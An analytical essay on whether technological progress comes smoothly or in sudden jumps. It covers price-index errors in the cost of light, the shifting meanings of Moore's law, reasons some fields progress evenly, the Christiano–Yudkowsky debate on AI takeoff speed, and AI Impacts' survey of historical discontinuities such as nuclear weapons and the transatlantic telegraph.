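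Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century. An error of less than 4% a year is enough to produce that. The gap is similar in Britain. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, report that GDP per head in 2000 was 15 times its 1800 level, while the cost of light had fallen to less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 level and each person used 6,500 times as much light.

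Much of the error arises when one product replaces another. A statistician can follow the price of whale oil, then of gas, then of electricity, and never record what people saved by switching. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in the *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, point out that Nordhaus avoided this by pricing the light instead of the lamp. They also note that new goods tend to enter official indexes late. The US consumer price index excluded cars until 1935, although quality-adjusted car prices had been falling by about 5% a year since 1906, and faster in the first decade. An official series can therefore begin after a technology's fastest progress is over.

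Nordhaus then guessed at the error for the whole economy. Official figures had US real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992, but he put the true rise between 40-fold and 190-fold. The economist Charles Hulten checked this by working backwards from average disposable income in 1991, about $17,200. The official figure implies that an American in 1800 lived on the equivalent of $1,300 a year. Nordhaus's figures imply $430 or $90, which Bresnahan and Gordon find hard to believe. Light is an extreme case, and the ten-thousandth lumen is worth much less to a household than the first.

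None of this proves that the official figures concealed any jumps, because an error of 4% every year makes a smooth curve less steep but no less smooth. The lamp records are better evidence. According to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, an electric bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and 14.2 in 1990, and a compact fluorescent bulb gave 68.3 in 1992. That put the fluorescent bulb 97 years ahead of the trend from 1883 to 1990. Measured by how much light an hour's work could buy, using the BBC figures for 1920 and 1990, the jump is roughly 35 years. Offices had used fluorescent tubes for decades by then, so both jumps partly reflect which lamps Nordhaus compared. But even a real jump of that size would hardly show in GDP, because people spend so little on light.

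### What "Moore's law" has referred to

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote an article on the future of integrated circuits for *Electronics* magazine. Putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper, up to the point where too many chips came out defective. Moore plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. That number had doubled about every year, from a single transistor in 1959 to 50 or 60 components in 1965, and he extended the line to about 65,000 in 1975. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalls that he did not expect the extrapolation to be very precise, but the chips of the next ten years fell close to the line.

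In 1975 he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years, but not until about 1980. He expected a dense new kind of memory chip that Intel was developing to keep up the old pace for a while. But alpha particles from the packaging corrupted the data in these chips, so Intel never sold them as memories, and the slowdown began at once.

Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, argues that Moore's law, which people take for one accurate law, is a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. By the early 1980s, the name referred to the density of memory chips. People later applied it to the number of transistors on a processor as well, and then to processor speed. Mollick describes this as labeling existing trends after the fact. In the popular version, chip performance doubles every 18 months, but Moore told Scientific American, in *Gordon E.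 Moore*, that he never said 18 months.

| Version | Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 forecast | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,000 times |
| 1975 forecast, for the years after 1980 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 32 times |
| Popular version | Chip performance | 18 months | 100 times |
| Mollick's fit, late 1970s to mid-1990s | Transistors per square millimetre of memory chip | 26 months | 25 times |

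The 1975 version of Moore's famous graph also includes no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that few products of those years came close to the potential limit. That is a fair reason to omit them if the aim is to show what the best factories could do, but it also means that the expected line helped determine which points appeared. Mollick writes that the graph would look much less regular with the missing chips included. Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the graph in 1977 in two widely read magazines. Moore's caption had referred to "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce's mentioned only circuit complexity, so his readers had no way of knowing that the graph omitted chips.

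Moore opened his 1995 paper by joking that the name "Moore's Law" had "come to refer to almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that makes a roughly straight line on semi-log paper, which is graph paper with one logarithmic axis. He wrote that he hesitated to review the name's origins in case that restricted its definition. In a later chapter in *Understanding Moore's Law*, he added that people had connected the name to nearly any exponential change in technology, not just in semiconductors.

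A law can never be wrong if the quantity it describes can be changed whenever the trend breaks, but individual versions of it can be wrong, and their record is mixed. The 1965 forecast was for a specific quantity over ten years, and the thousandfold increase it predicted was about right, which is impressive. The 1975 forecast was right about the rate but wrong about when that rate would begin.

### When a smooth line is informative

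A smooth line is evidence to the extent that it could have turned out uneven. The vehicle's six grades would have fit any six speeds. An exponential curve has only two adjustable numbers, the starting level and the growth rate, so when an analyst fits one to six points, four of them could miss it. Points that arrive after the analyst has drawn the line are better evidence, and Moore's first forecast could be checked against a decade of them.

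In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr writes that most people start out suspicious of extrapolating AI progress. They change their minds after making their own guesses about the future and noticing that straight-line extrapolations did better, rather than through debate. He offers this as an illustration more than as proof. He also warns that with about 20 usable data points, nobody can reliably tell a change of trend from noise. That counts against confident claims of smoothness as much as against confident claims of a break.

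A smooth metric can also be useful even when everything underlying it is rough. Moore agreed with his Scientific American interviewer that the line on semi-log paper smooths over many difficult engineering struggles. A computer maker planning its next product could ignore those struggles and rely on the line. Similarly, a finance ministry can sensibly use the trend in GDP to forecast GDP. But it is a mistake to expect the same smoothness from something the metric doesn't measure, such as the arrival of a particular invention.

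### What makes a metric well chosen

An analyst should choose both the metric and the rule for which data points count before seeing the data. Moore had his metric in 1965, but he didn't state the rule that excluded the chips of 1965–68 until 1979, when he explained the gap. A stricter analyst could have somebody else choose the metric without seeing the results. Choosing early doesn't guarantee that the metric will stay relevant, though. Moore originally assumed that chips competed with circuits wired together from separate parts, but within ten years the industry was selling memory chips and microprocessors that nobody could have made that way.

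The units should mean something apart from the graph, as kilometres per hour do, unlike the vehicle's grades. Real GDP is given in dollars, but a "chained" dollar is not worth a dollar at any particular year's prices, and the parts of chained GDP do not add up to the whole. Whelan shows that if people subtract real computer output from US real GDP anyway, the rest of the economy seems to have grown only 2.1% a year in 1996–98, compared with 3.8% for the total. This would lead them to the badly mistaken conclusion that computers were responsible for nearly half of all growth.

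It is harder to find a metric close to what users value, because the easiest things to count are often not the things people want. Intel sold a 486 processor in 1989 that ran 20 million instructions per second, and by 1991 it had a version that ran 41 million. Both had the same number of transistors, so a graph of transistor counts doesn't show the doubling in speed. Similarly, Bresnahan and Gordon observe that researchers can measure a car's weight, but buyers care instead about its ride and handling, which may be impossible to measure.

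Finally, the metric should stay the same across the whole graph. The metric called "Moore's law" has not. But a statistician can take this rule too far. The 37.4% growth rate for 1998 came from keeping 1970 prices fixed for 28 years. It makes more sense to keep the procedure fixed and let the weights change with people's spending, as a chain index does. Even then, the procedure will need occasional changes. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) explains that the agency periodically changes its methods, estimates many quarterly figures by interpolation and sometimes smooths volatile data with a moving average, so anyone looking for jumps should also check the source data. Publishing a second metric also helps. When the US genome institute changed its coverage rule, it kept publishing the cost per raw megabase, which the new rule did not affect.

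## What would make progress smooth in some fields and sudden in others?

Some technologies may improve more evenly than others, even on a well-chosen metric. The proposed reasons matter to the selection dispute because each implies which fields should have smooth metrics. For example, if chip prices stay on trend because thousands of engineers are competing, they are poor evidence about a field with only a few researchers.

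### Many people pushing on one metric

Christiano's main explanation is optimization, meaning deliberate effort to improve a particular quantity. When many people want a metric to rise, they try the obvious ideas early, so an idea that would double it overnight rarely goes unused for years. The gains that remain are mostly small and take work. When nobody is trying to improve a property, those ideas haven't been tried, and the property can change a lot when engineers alter a design for some other reason. For example, a pump redesigned to save fuel might also turn out half as noisy.

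This suggests that progress should be smoother on value proxies than on features. A value proxy is a metric close to what users want overall, such as cost per unit of service. A feature is a single property that captures only part of a technology's value, such as the maximum height a machine can reach.

Optimization should also make the record smoother than the history of any one project. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only when its builders hear about a training trick. Christiano expected that to happen all the time to individual projects but not to the best system in the world, whose builders have usually found such tricks already.

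The game of Go fits the argument about neglected fields. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the transcript of a conversation a week later, Christiano says that Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) per year from 1980 to 2015, with very little investment. DeepMind then put a large team on the problem. Christiano at first thought its later program AlphaZero was five or six years ahead of the trend, but his best guess rose to about ten years.

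A contributor to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that what designers aim for matters more than how skilled they are. On this view, even people as clumsy at design as evolution would make smooth progress in usefulness if they kept judging their products by how useful they were.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that this depends on how performance varies across the possible designs. If small changes to a design usually bring small improvements, engineers who keep making them will progress steadily. But if nearby designs all perform about equally until one performs far better, the same engineers will get nowhere for years and then gain a great deal at once. Hiring more of them might make the jump happen sooner, but it would be just as large. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for approaches that people have already explored, and weaker for those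 that have only just become possible.

### Many small gains added together

Progress can also be smooth because it is a sum. Suppose that n independent gains make up a year's progress, each with an average size m and a standard deviation s, the usual measure of spread. The average total is n × m. Because high and low gains partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total is only √n × s. The relative fluctuation is therefore

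(√n × s) / (n × m) = (s / m) / √n

If a year's progress is the sum of n similar, independent gains, and the standard deviation of each gain equals its average, the year's total typically varies by 1/√n of its average. That is 10% for 100 gains and 50% for four. A metric that grows 7% in an average year would typically grow between 6.3% and 7.7% with 100 gains a year, and between 3.5% and 10.5% with four.

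Even the more uneven of those curves has no jump close to a ten-year discontinuity. With four gains a year, a jump that large would require a single gain 40 times the average size, and with 100 gains a year, 1,000 times the average. Having few gains a year makes a curve uneven, but large jumps require gains of very unequal size.

The calculation also assumes that the gains are similar in size. If one of the 100 accounts for half of the expected progress and the other 99 share the rest, the total fluctuates by about 50%, as much as with four equal gains. The calculation further assumes that the gains are independent, but a war or a shortage of one material can speed up or hold back many projects together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair raises the fluctuation for 100 equal gains from 10% to 33%.

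Finally, for progress to be smooth, each small improvement has to raise the metric by itself. A reader of a blog post by Hanson pointed out that many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, but none of them alone increased the maximum yield of a nuclear device. Together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

### How lumpy is innovation?

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in fewer and larger packages than usual. He writes that a vast literature on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations, and he treats nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. He thought one unusually large advance, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, should change this picture about as little as one big earthquake changes estimates of how earthquakes vary in size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

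Robin Hanson proposed citations as a test of how lumpy progress is in different fields, since bigger advances tend to attract more of them. A paper in *Science* had compared disciplines by dividing each article's citations by the average for its discipline and year. Most disciplines followed the same curve, which was close to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports a broader conclusion, that academic progress measured by citations is not lumpy in any field.

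The shared curve doesn't support a claim that strong. It is evidence that disciplines are about equally lumpy, but they could all be very lumpy, because a lognormal distribution can have a long upper tail. If the natural logarithms of citation counts have a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of papers receive about 9% of all citations. If the standard deviation is 2, they receive about 37%. If gains in technology varied in the same way, a field would need about 170 gains a year to bring the fluctuation in its yearly progress down to 10% with a standard deviation of 1, and about 5,400 with a standard deviation of 2.

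Hanson later added that citation counts might depend on an advance's rank within its field, not its size. Every field would then have the same citation curve, even if progress were far lumpier in some than in others. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on patent value might be more relevant. His earthquake comparison also poses a problem for gradualists, because a few quiet decades are weak evidence that a large earthquake won't happen.

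### Budgets, bottlenecks and roadmaps

A metric can change smoothly over time because spending does. Companies usually raise research budgets gradually, since they have to find and train people. Christiano acknowledged that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if cumulative spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He also thought that the size of the steps users see depends partly on arbitrary decisions about when to release a product.

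Bottlenecks make the metrics of whole products smoother. If the battery makes up a fifth of a machine's cost, a free battery would lower the machine's cost by only a fifth. Yudkowsky used a similar argument, along with averaging, to explain why world GDP is so smooth.

An industry can also plan its own trend. Chipmakers, for example, use a roadmap, which is a shared plan for what each generation of products should achieve and when. Suppliers prepare their machines and materials for those dates. A company that falls behind has a reason to spend more, while one that gets far ahead may have to wait for its suppliers. The trend is then partly a target that people are trying to hit, so a forecaster can learn little from its smoothness about industries without a roadmap. Christiano said that AI was acquiring a roadmap, though a less clear one than in semiconductors (Christiano and colleagues).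 Yudkowsky answered that he "sure wasn't imagining there was a roadmap to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with a human-like breadth of ability).

Roadmaps probably add to the selection problem. An industry that plans by a metric has good reason to record it carefully for decades, and anyone looking for a long data series needs records like that.

### New physics and thresholds

Small improvements to a chemical explosive can't make it release more energy than its chemical bonds store. Splitting atomic nuclei releases roughly a million times as much energy per unit of weight, so switching to this new principle made a very large jump possible.

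A jump in performance from new physics may not be useful at once. Lasers had a huge physical advantage over earlier lamps, but the first laser had little practical use. Its builders could make a crude version and improve it later. The makers of the atomic bomb had very little fissile material and a war to fight, so they had strong reasons to make the first device a working weapon.

A jump can also occur when a machine first becomes good enough for a task. An aircraft that can fly only nine tenths of the way across the Atlantic cannot set a speed record for crossing it, however fast it is. This is why the 1919 flight could put the record centuries ahead of the trend set by ships. Similarly, Yudkowsky considered a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations almost worthless economically. He added that the same car might be very valuable in a new city built around it, so the threshold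 also depends on the surroundings.

The law can create thresholds too. Yudkowsky argued that a digital currency 10% better than e-gold, an earlier system, would have achieved nothing because e-gold was already illegal. Someone had to invent something like Bitcoin, which regulators could not easily stop.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) considers a related argument, that bicycle safety could jump when self-driving cars become common. A self-driving car has to be good enough at everything before anyone will let it drive, and by then it may be far better than humans at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people can usually adopt a new technology in parts. For instance, drivers already used computers to find their way, so navigation would not jump along with bicycle safety.

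Some metrics also start high because nothing earlier could score on them. The first aeroplane did not fly very far, fast or high, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had built an inch-wide one first. AI Impacts argues that such starts rarely matter, because an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader metric that people already tracked, such as how well they can turn resources into profit. This is plausible, though AI Impacts had not searched specifically for counterexamples. It also argues against the idea that simple inventions cause jumps because people find them in a single step, since society has made many simple inventions and jumps still seem rare.

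### Feedback

In a process with feedback, the output of each round becomes the input of the next. After n rounds, a nuclear reaction with multiplication factor k is at kⁿ times its starting level, so Yudkowsky's two reactions, with factors of 0.999 and 1.001, end up far apart after 10,000 rounds.

The gap takes many rounds to grow large. After 100 rounds, the reactions are at about 90% and 111% of their starting levels, and after 1,000 rounds at 37% and 272%. Whether the process seems sudden therefore depends on how long each round lasts. 10,000 rounds take ten seconds if each lasts a thousandth of a second, but more than 800 years if each lasts a month.

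Researchers can sometimes see a critical point coming. Suppose an outside source keeps feeding neutrons into a pile that is still below k = 1. Each one leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. On an ordinary graph, the total seems to shoot upwards without warning, but one divided by the total is 1 − k, which falls to zero at the critical point. If k rises steadily as the builders add material, this quantity falls in a straight line, which they can extend to predict when the pile will become critical. But they need to know the theory to choose that metric.

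AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate events. Interest on savings, for example, is a feedback loop that produces smooth exponential growth. Anyone who predicts a sudden change from feedback therefore has to explain why a particular loop would be unusually fast and persistent.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI research would be such a loop. Christiano expected AI to double the speed of research gradually, with the first doubling taking perhaps 12 months, the next 6 and the next 3. If the times kept halving, all the doublings would fit into two years. This is gradual only in that each doubling gives warning of the next. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or even an hour.

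### Secrets

The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secrets" for discoverable facts that few people know yet. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that *Takeoff Speeds* assumes a world without valuable secrets about AI. Everybody in that world knows which lines of research are worth funding, and rivals are already funding all of them, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

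Yudkowsky thinks the real world is nothing like this. If it were, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready before Covid-19, because somebody would have calculated how much they could earn in a pandemic. He also cites the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks before the financial markets seemed to react. Christiano found that the market had fallen 2.5% over two weeks, then another 1.5% between a Friday's close and the following Tuesday's opening. That looks more gradual than sudden, but Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande itself.

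Christiano was betting that a newcomer's technology would usually appear while it was still slightly worse than the existing one, though he did not deny that a newcomer with a better idea can win by a large margin. Suppose an old technology improves 2% a year, and a new one starts at a tenth of its performance but improves 20% a year. The new one catches up after about 14 years. The best available performance then starts to grow much faster, but it doesn't jump. In yearly data, the best available performance would be about eight years ahead of the old trend one year later.

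An observer would have 14 years of warning from following both technologies but none from following only the record. Secrecy makes a lack of warning more likely, because few people know that the new technology is worth following. Secrecy can also produce a real jump if the technology's owners develop it privately and reveal it only when it is far ahead.

### Where does a field end?

Christiano's claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields depends on what counts as a field. Powered flight was a sparse field when the Wright brothers worked in it, but it was part of transport, which was crowded. Yudkowsky thought the first atomic pile and bomb were a similar case when compared with all military research. In his view, advances very often come from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap", even within a large field.

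The claim that crowded fields progress smoothly can fit any history if a gradualist draws the field's boundary after seeing the result. They can count only the small team behind a jump, which makes the field uncrowded, or the whole industry when progress was smooth, which makes it crowded.

The boundary of a field matters so much because averaging smooths out fluctuations. If 25 independent subfields of equal size each fluctuate by 50%, their total fluctuates by only 10%, so it can be correct to call the subfields jumpy and the industry smooth. A fairer test would fix the metric in advance and use it to define the field. If the metric were the cost of carrying a passenger 100 kilometres, the field would include everyone trying to lower that cost, whatever kind of vehicle they were building.

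Christiano replied to the Wright brothers example that the Flyer had to get much better before it was important. He added that aviation became an industry as this happened, and that its initial unimportance was closely related to why so few people worked on it. His reply works well when progress is measured by effects that people care about widely, which are the subject of his claim. The first flight did not change the cost of passenger travel, for example, though it could still have been a jump in powered flight.

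The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano. By his own estimate, the United States accounted for about 35% of world munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project to build the bomb took only a couple of percent of total munitions spending, so the jump came from a small part of a very crowded field. Christiano answered that the bomb would have needed a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars more to significantly improve destruction or deterrence per dollar. Yudkowsky had already objected that somebody could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, especially by dividing the destruction by the whole industry's spending. Destruction per dollar is a reasonable measure for a government choosing how to equip its forces, but a government threatened with a single bomb cares about destruction per bomb.

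### What each cause predicts

Researchers could check the following predictions against historical data, provided that they assign each case to a row before looking at its graph.

| Field and metric | Expected pattern | Reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, steadily funded industry; value proxy | Smooth, with few ten-year jumps | People have taken the easy gains, and many small ones average out | Jumps as common as in neglected fields |
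| The same industry; a feature few people are trying to improve | Uneven | Changes made for other reasons can move it a long way | Features as smooth as value proxies |
| Neglected field that suddenly gets much more money; any metric | A jump when plotted against time, a smaller one against spending | Easy gains are still available | No change of pace after the money arrives |
| Task with a minimum requirement; the record for that task | A jump when a new kind of machine first qualifies | Earlier versions could not score at all | New kinds of machine that usually enter just above the old record |
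| Technology that uses new physics; the quantity the physics governs | Sometimes a very large jump, especially if crude versions are too costly to build | The old limit no longer applies | First versions that nearly always perform close to the old trend |
| Fast feedback near a critical point; output | Sudden, even if the input changes gradually | Small differences multiply over many rounds | Output that rises only in proportion to the input |
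| Product with many necessary parts; total cost | Smooth, even if the cost of one part jumps | The other parts still cost as much as before | Frequent jumps in total cost caused by one minor part |

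## How often do jumps turn up when researchers look for them?

AI Impacts spent at least four years investigating inventions that might have put some metric far ahead of its trend. It looked where it expected to find jumps, so its sample should have the opposite bias from the one Yudkowsky suspected in gradualists' examples. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, made a much quicker count from a list of technologies that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Both counts are rough, and they are easy to misread because one covers metrics and the other covers whole fields.

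### How AI Impacts chose its cases

AI Impacts offered a bounty on its website for suggestions, asked questions on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. It collected about ninety suggestions. By its own account, as of December 2019 it had either not started or not finished work on around fifty of them.

For each suggestion they took up, the researchers looked for historical data on metrics the invention might have changed. If somebody told them that fishing hooks became far stronger in 1997, for example, they might look up the strength of hooks, their cost, or the number of fish one hook could catch. They favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump, but left out those that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street after her household found out how cheap a grocer's seltzer was.

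The researchers chose metrics largely according to what data they could find. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports, for example, that penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective against syphilis than the drug before it, but was much less terrible to take. A jump was therefore most likely to appear in the overall burden of treatment, including the suffering it caused, but no figures for that were readily available. So although the search favoured jumps in its choice of inventions, it may have missed some because nobody had measured the relevant quantity.

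The researchers then estimated the earlier trend afresh at every data point, using the average rate of progress between the latest record and some earlier one. If the records did not curve upwards, they usually assumed a straight line, and in ambiguous cases they leaned towards an exponential. When progress sped up, they started a new trend only at the third point, so one jump did not immediately raise their expectations for the next. They ignored any point with fewer than two earlier points to compare it with.

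Many jumps were "large", meaning worth a century or more of progress at the earlier rate, but not "robust", meaning clear of the earlier trend. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence, beating the previous record by about two metres. AI Impacts counted this as a jump of 138 years, because the average rate of growth since prehistoric times was so slow, but did not call it robust.

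### Ten events worth more than a century

The project covered 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 in its introduction and 38 in its summary, but all the percentages are based on 38. One area can include several trends. Structure height has four, including the tallest structure ever built and the tallest one standing at the time.

The number of events also differs from the number of jumps, since one event can move several trends. AI Impacts found that 63 events caused 88 jumps of at least ten years. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and five more caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 events departed from the researchers' best guess at a trend, often by more than a century, but the trend was too noisy, short or sparse for this to be remarkable.

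| Event | Year | Metric | Jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 |
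| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

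The five smaller robust events were the warship *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets that a rocket and explosive charges sent into orbit around the sun in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. The Eiffel Tower is listed for its 54-year jump over structures standing at the time. Its jump was nearly 10,000 years against the record for the tallest structure ever built, but that record had risen by only about nine metres since 1311, so AI Impacts did not treat the record as an established trend.

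Researchers found no jump from several famous inventions, including penicillin, breech-loading rifles and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom. Particle accelerators and chess programs also improved smoothly. So did long-distance telecommunications, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020). The page contains uncorrected errors, according to a January 2023 note, but they probably do not affect that conclusion.

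Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and 20 (53%) had a jump of some kind. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

AI Impacts meant its sample to be full of jumps, so the 32% is only a loose upper bound for technological metrics in general. Yet 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of even ten years, which supports the gradualist view. On the other side, ten events met the very demanding standard of a robust jump of a century. AI Impacts also studied some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed some jumps.

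A jump was often the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed fairly sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She describes the pattern across trends as a quick observation that needs checking. If checking confirms it, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should not expect progress to return to its old pace.

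### Four jumps in detail

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its weight. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the year 800, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 scored about 1.85, a growth rate of a little over 0.1% a year. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, scored about 4,500. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken around 6,800 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not directly to the chain reaction.

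The same page compares costs in 2014 dollars. Each additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 when the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests. Actual TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. The figures for conventional explosives are too low because they leave out the rest of the bomb. The comparison makes a thousandfold gain in energy per dollar very unlikely, but it can't show whether there was a modest gain or a loss.

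This seems to support the idea that progress is smooth on the metrics people care about most. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers one explanation, that people start a project as soon as it is worth the money, so nothing suddenly becomes much better value. She rejects this for nuclear weapons because most physicists did not think such a weapon possible until a few years before the first bomb, so nobody had considered it and decided to wait until it was cheaper. She also doubts that energy per dollar is the right metric. One aircraft could deliver a nuclear bomb, while delivering the same energy in ordinary bombs took many aircraft and crews, which cost much more than the explosives. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have dropped suddenly even though the cost of explosive energy did not.

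The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a large jump in message speed, but only for short messages. Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message across the ocean was by ship, at about 14 knots, and ships were gaining only about a fifth of a knot a year. The cable took over 16 hours to send a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* bases its calculation on a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length, which would have taken about four hours. That works out at 455 knots, a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace estimates that a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed within weeks, and messages went by ship again until 1866.

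Aircraft were fast enough to beat ships long before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about the average speed of the record liner of 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have made the crossing at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. An aircraft could not fly the whole way until 1919, so sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed entered the record for crossings at once. That flight raised the record by 80 knots, while ships had raised it by 15 in the 68 years to 1909.

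A forecaster could have predicted this kind of jump. Grace gives the example of ballistic missiles, which have no power for most of their flight and so must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. She puts the minimum speed at roughly 7,000 knots, at a time when the fastest aircraft crossing was below 300. Anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have expected the record to jump as soon as a rocket had the range to cross.

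The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, sent its shells 42.3 kilometres up. Grace's post gives the previous record as around one mile, but the project's own data show a German naval gun reaching about 17 kilometres in 1914. The 227-year jump is based on that higher figure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) says it may have missed other guns. But even if altitude had risen steadily over those four years, each year would have contained more than fifty years of progress.

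The gun was not a great military success. It fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly, and could only hit targets the size of a city. It was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the jump reflects a change more in what people wanted than in what they could do.

These numbers depend heavily on the choice between a straight line and an exponential. The next table shows each jump calculated both ways from the project's data. AI Impacts used the straight line for every row except nuclear weapons.

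| Jump | Record before | New record | Against a straight line | Against an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1.85 times TNT | 4,500 times TNT | 3.8 million years | 6,800 years |
| First telegraph | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 years | 200 years |
| Second telegraph | 455 knots | 35,400 knots | 1,335 years | 12 years |
| Non-stop flight | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 years | 100 years |
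| Paris Gun | 17 km | 42 km | 227 years | 60 years |

Nuclear weapons and the first telegraph are jumps of well over a century whether the earlier trend is treated as a straight line or an exponential. With an exponential, the flight is borderline and the Paris Gun would no longer count as a large jump. The second telegraph nearly disappears, because its earlier trend includes the first cable, which makes the exponential very steep. A straight line is a reasonable choice for the speed of ships, but someone who preferred exponentials could shorten the list of ten without disputing any historical facts.

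The choice of metric can have a similar effect. In a later addition to the project, AI Impacts (2022) looked at the highest altitude reached by a person. It found one jump of ten years or more since 1800, a 23-year jump when Yuri Gagarin went into space in 1961. The altitude reached by objects had six such jumps between 1783 and 1957. Unlike the series for objects, the series for people includes mountain climbers, who had been higher than the early balloons.

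### Features jumped more than overall performance

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they came to the purpose of the activity. It put "performance proxies", which measure roughly what an activity is for but leave out its cost, between features and value proxies. The size of a ship is a feature, the cotton one worker can gin in a day is a performance proxy, and the real price of books is a value proxy.

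| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Performance proxies for products | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |

Christiano's argument about optimization predicts this pattern. Shipowners wanted cheap and reliable transport, and size was only one way of getting it, so an engineer like Isambard Kingdom Brunel had room to build a ship five times as heavy as any before it. That ship, the *Great Eastern*, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The argument implies that forecasters should expect fewer jumps in well-chosen metrics, which measure what a product does for its users, than in the product's most striking dimension.

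But there is very little evidence about value proxies. The sample included only three, and no jump was found in any of them. If each had the same 53% chance of a jump as the sample as a whole, the chance of finding none in three would be about one in ten. Grace also warns that these trends were especially hard to measure. For the cost-effectiveness of explosives, AI Impacts had no long series of prices, so it could not have calculated the size of any jump. The price of books fell sharply after the invention of printing, but the earlier trend was too unclear to say what this meant. So although no jumps were found in these cases, it would be too strong to call the trends smooth.

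One weakness of the figure for product features is that 46 of the 88 jumps concern the height of structures or the size of ships. Most of the jumps in ship size disappear if the trend is modeled as a hyperbola. Features are also easier to measure than value, and abrupt examples of them may come to mind more readily than abrupt examples of other metrics, which would make the contrast in the table too large.

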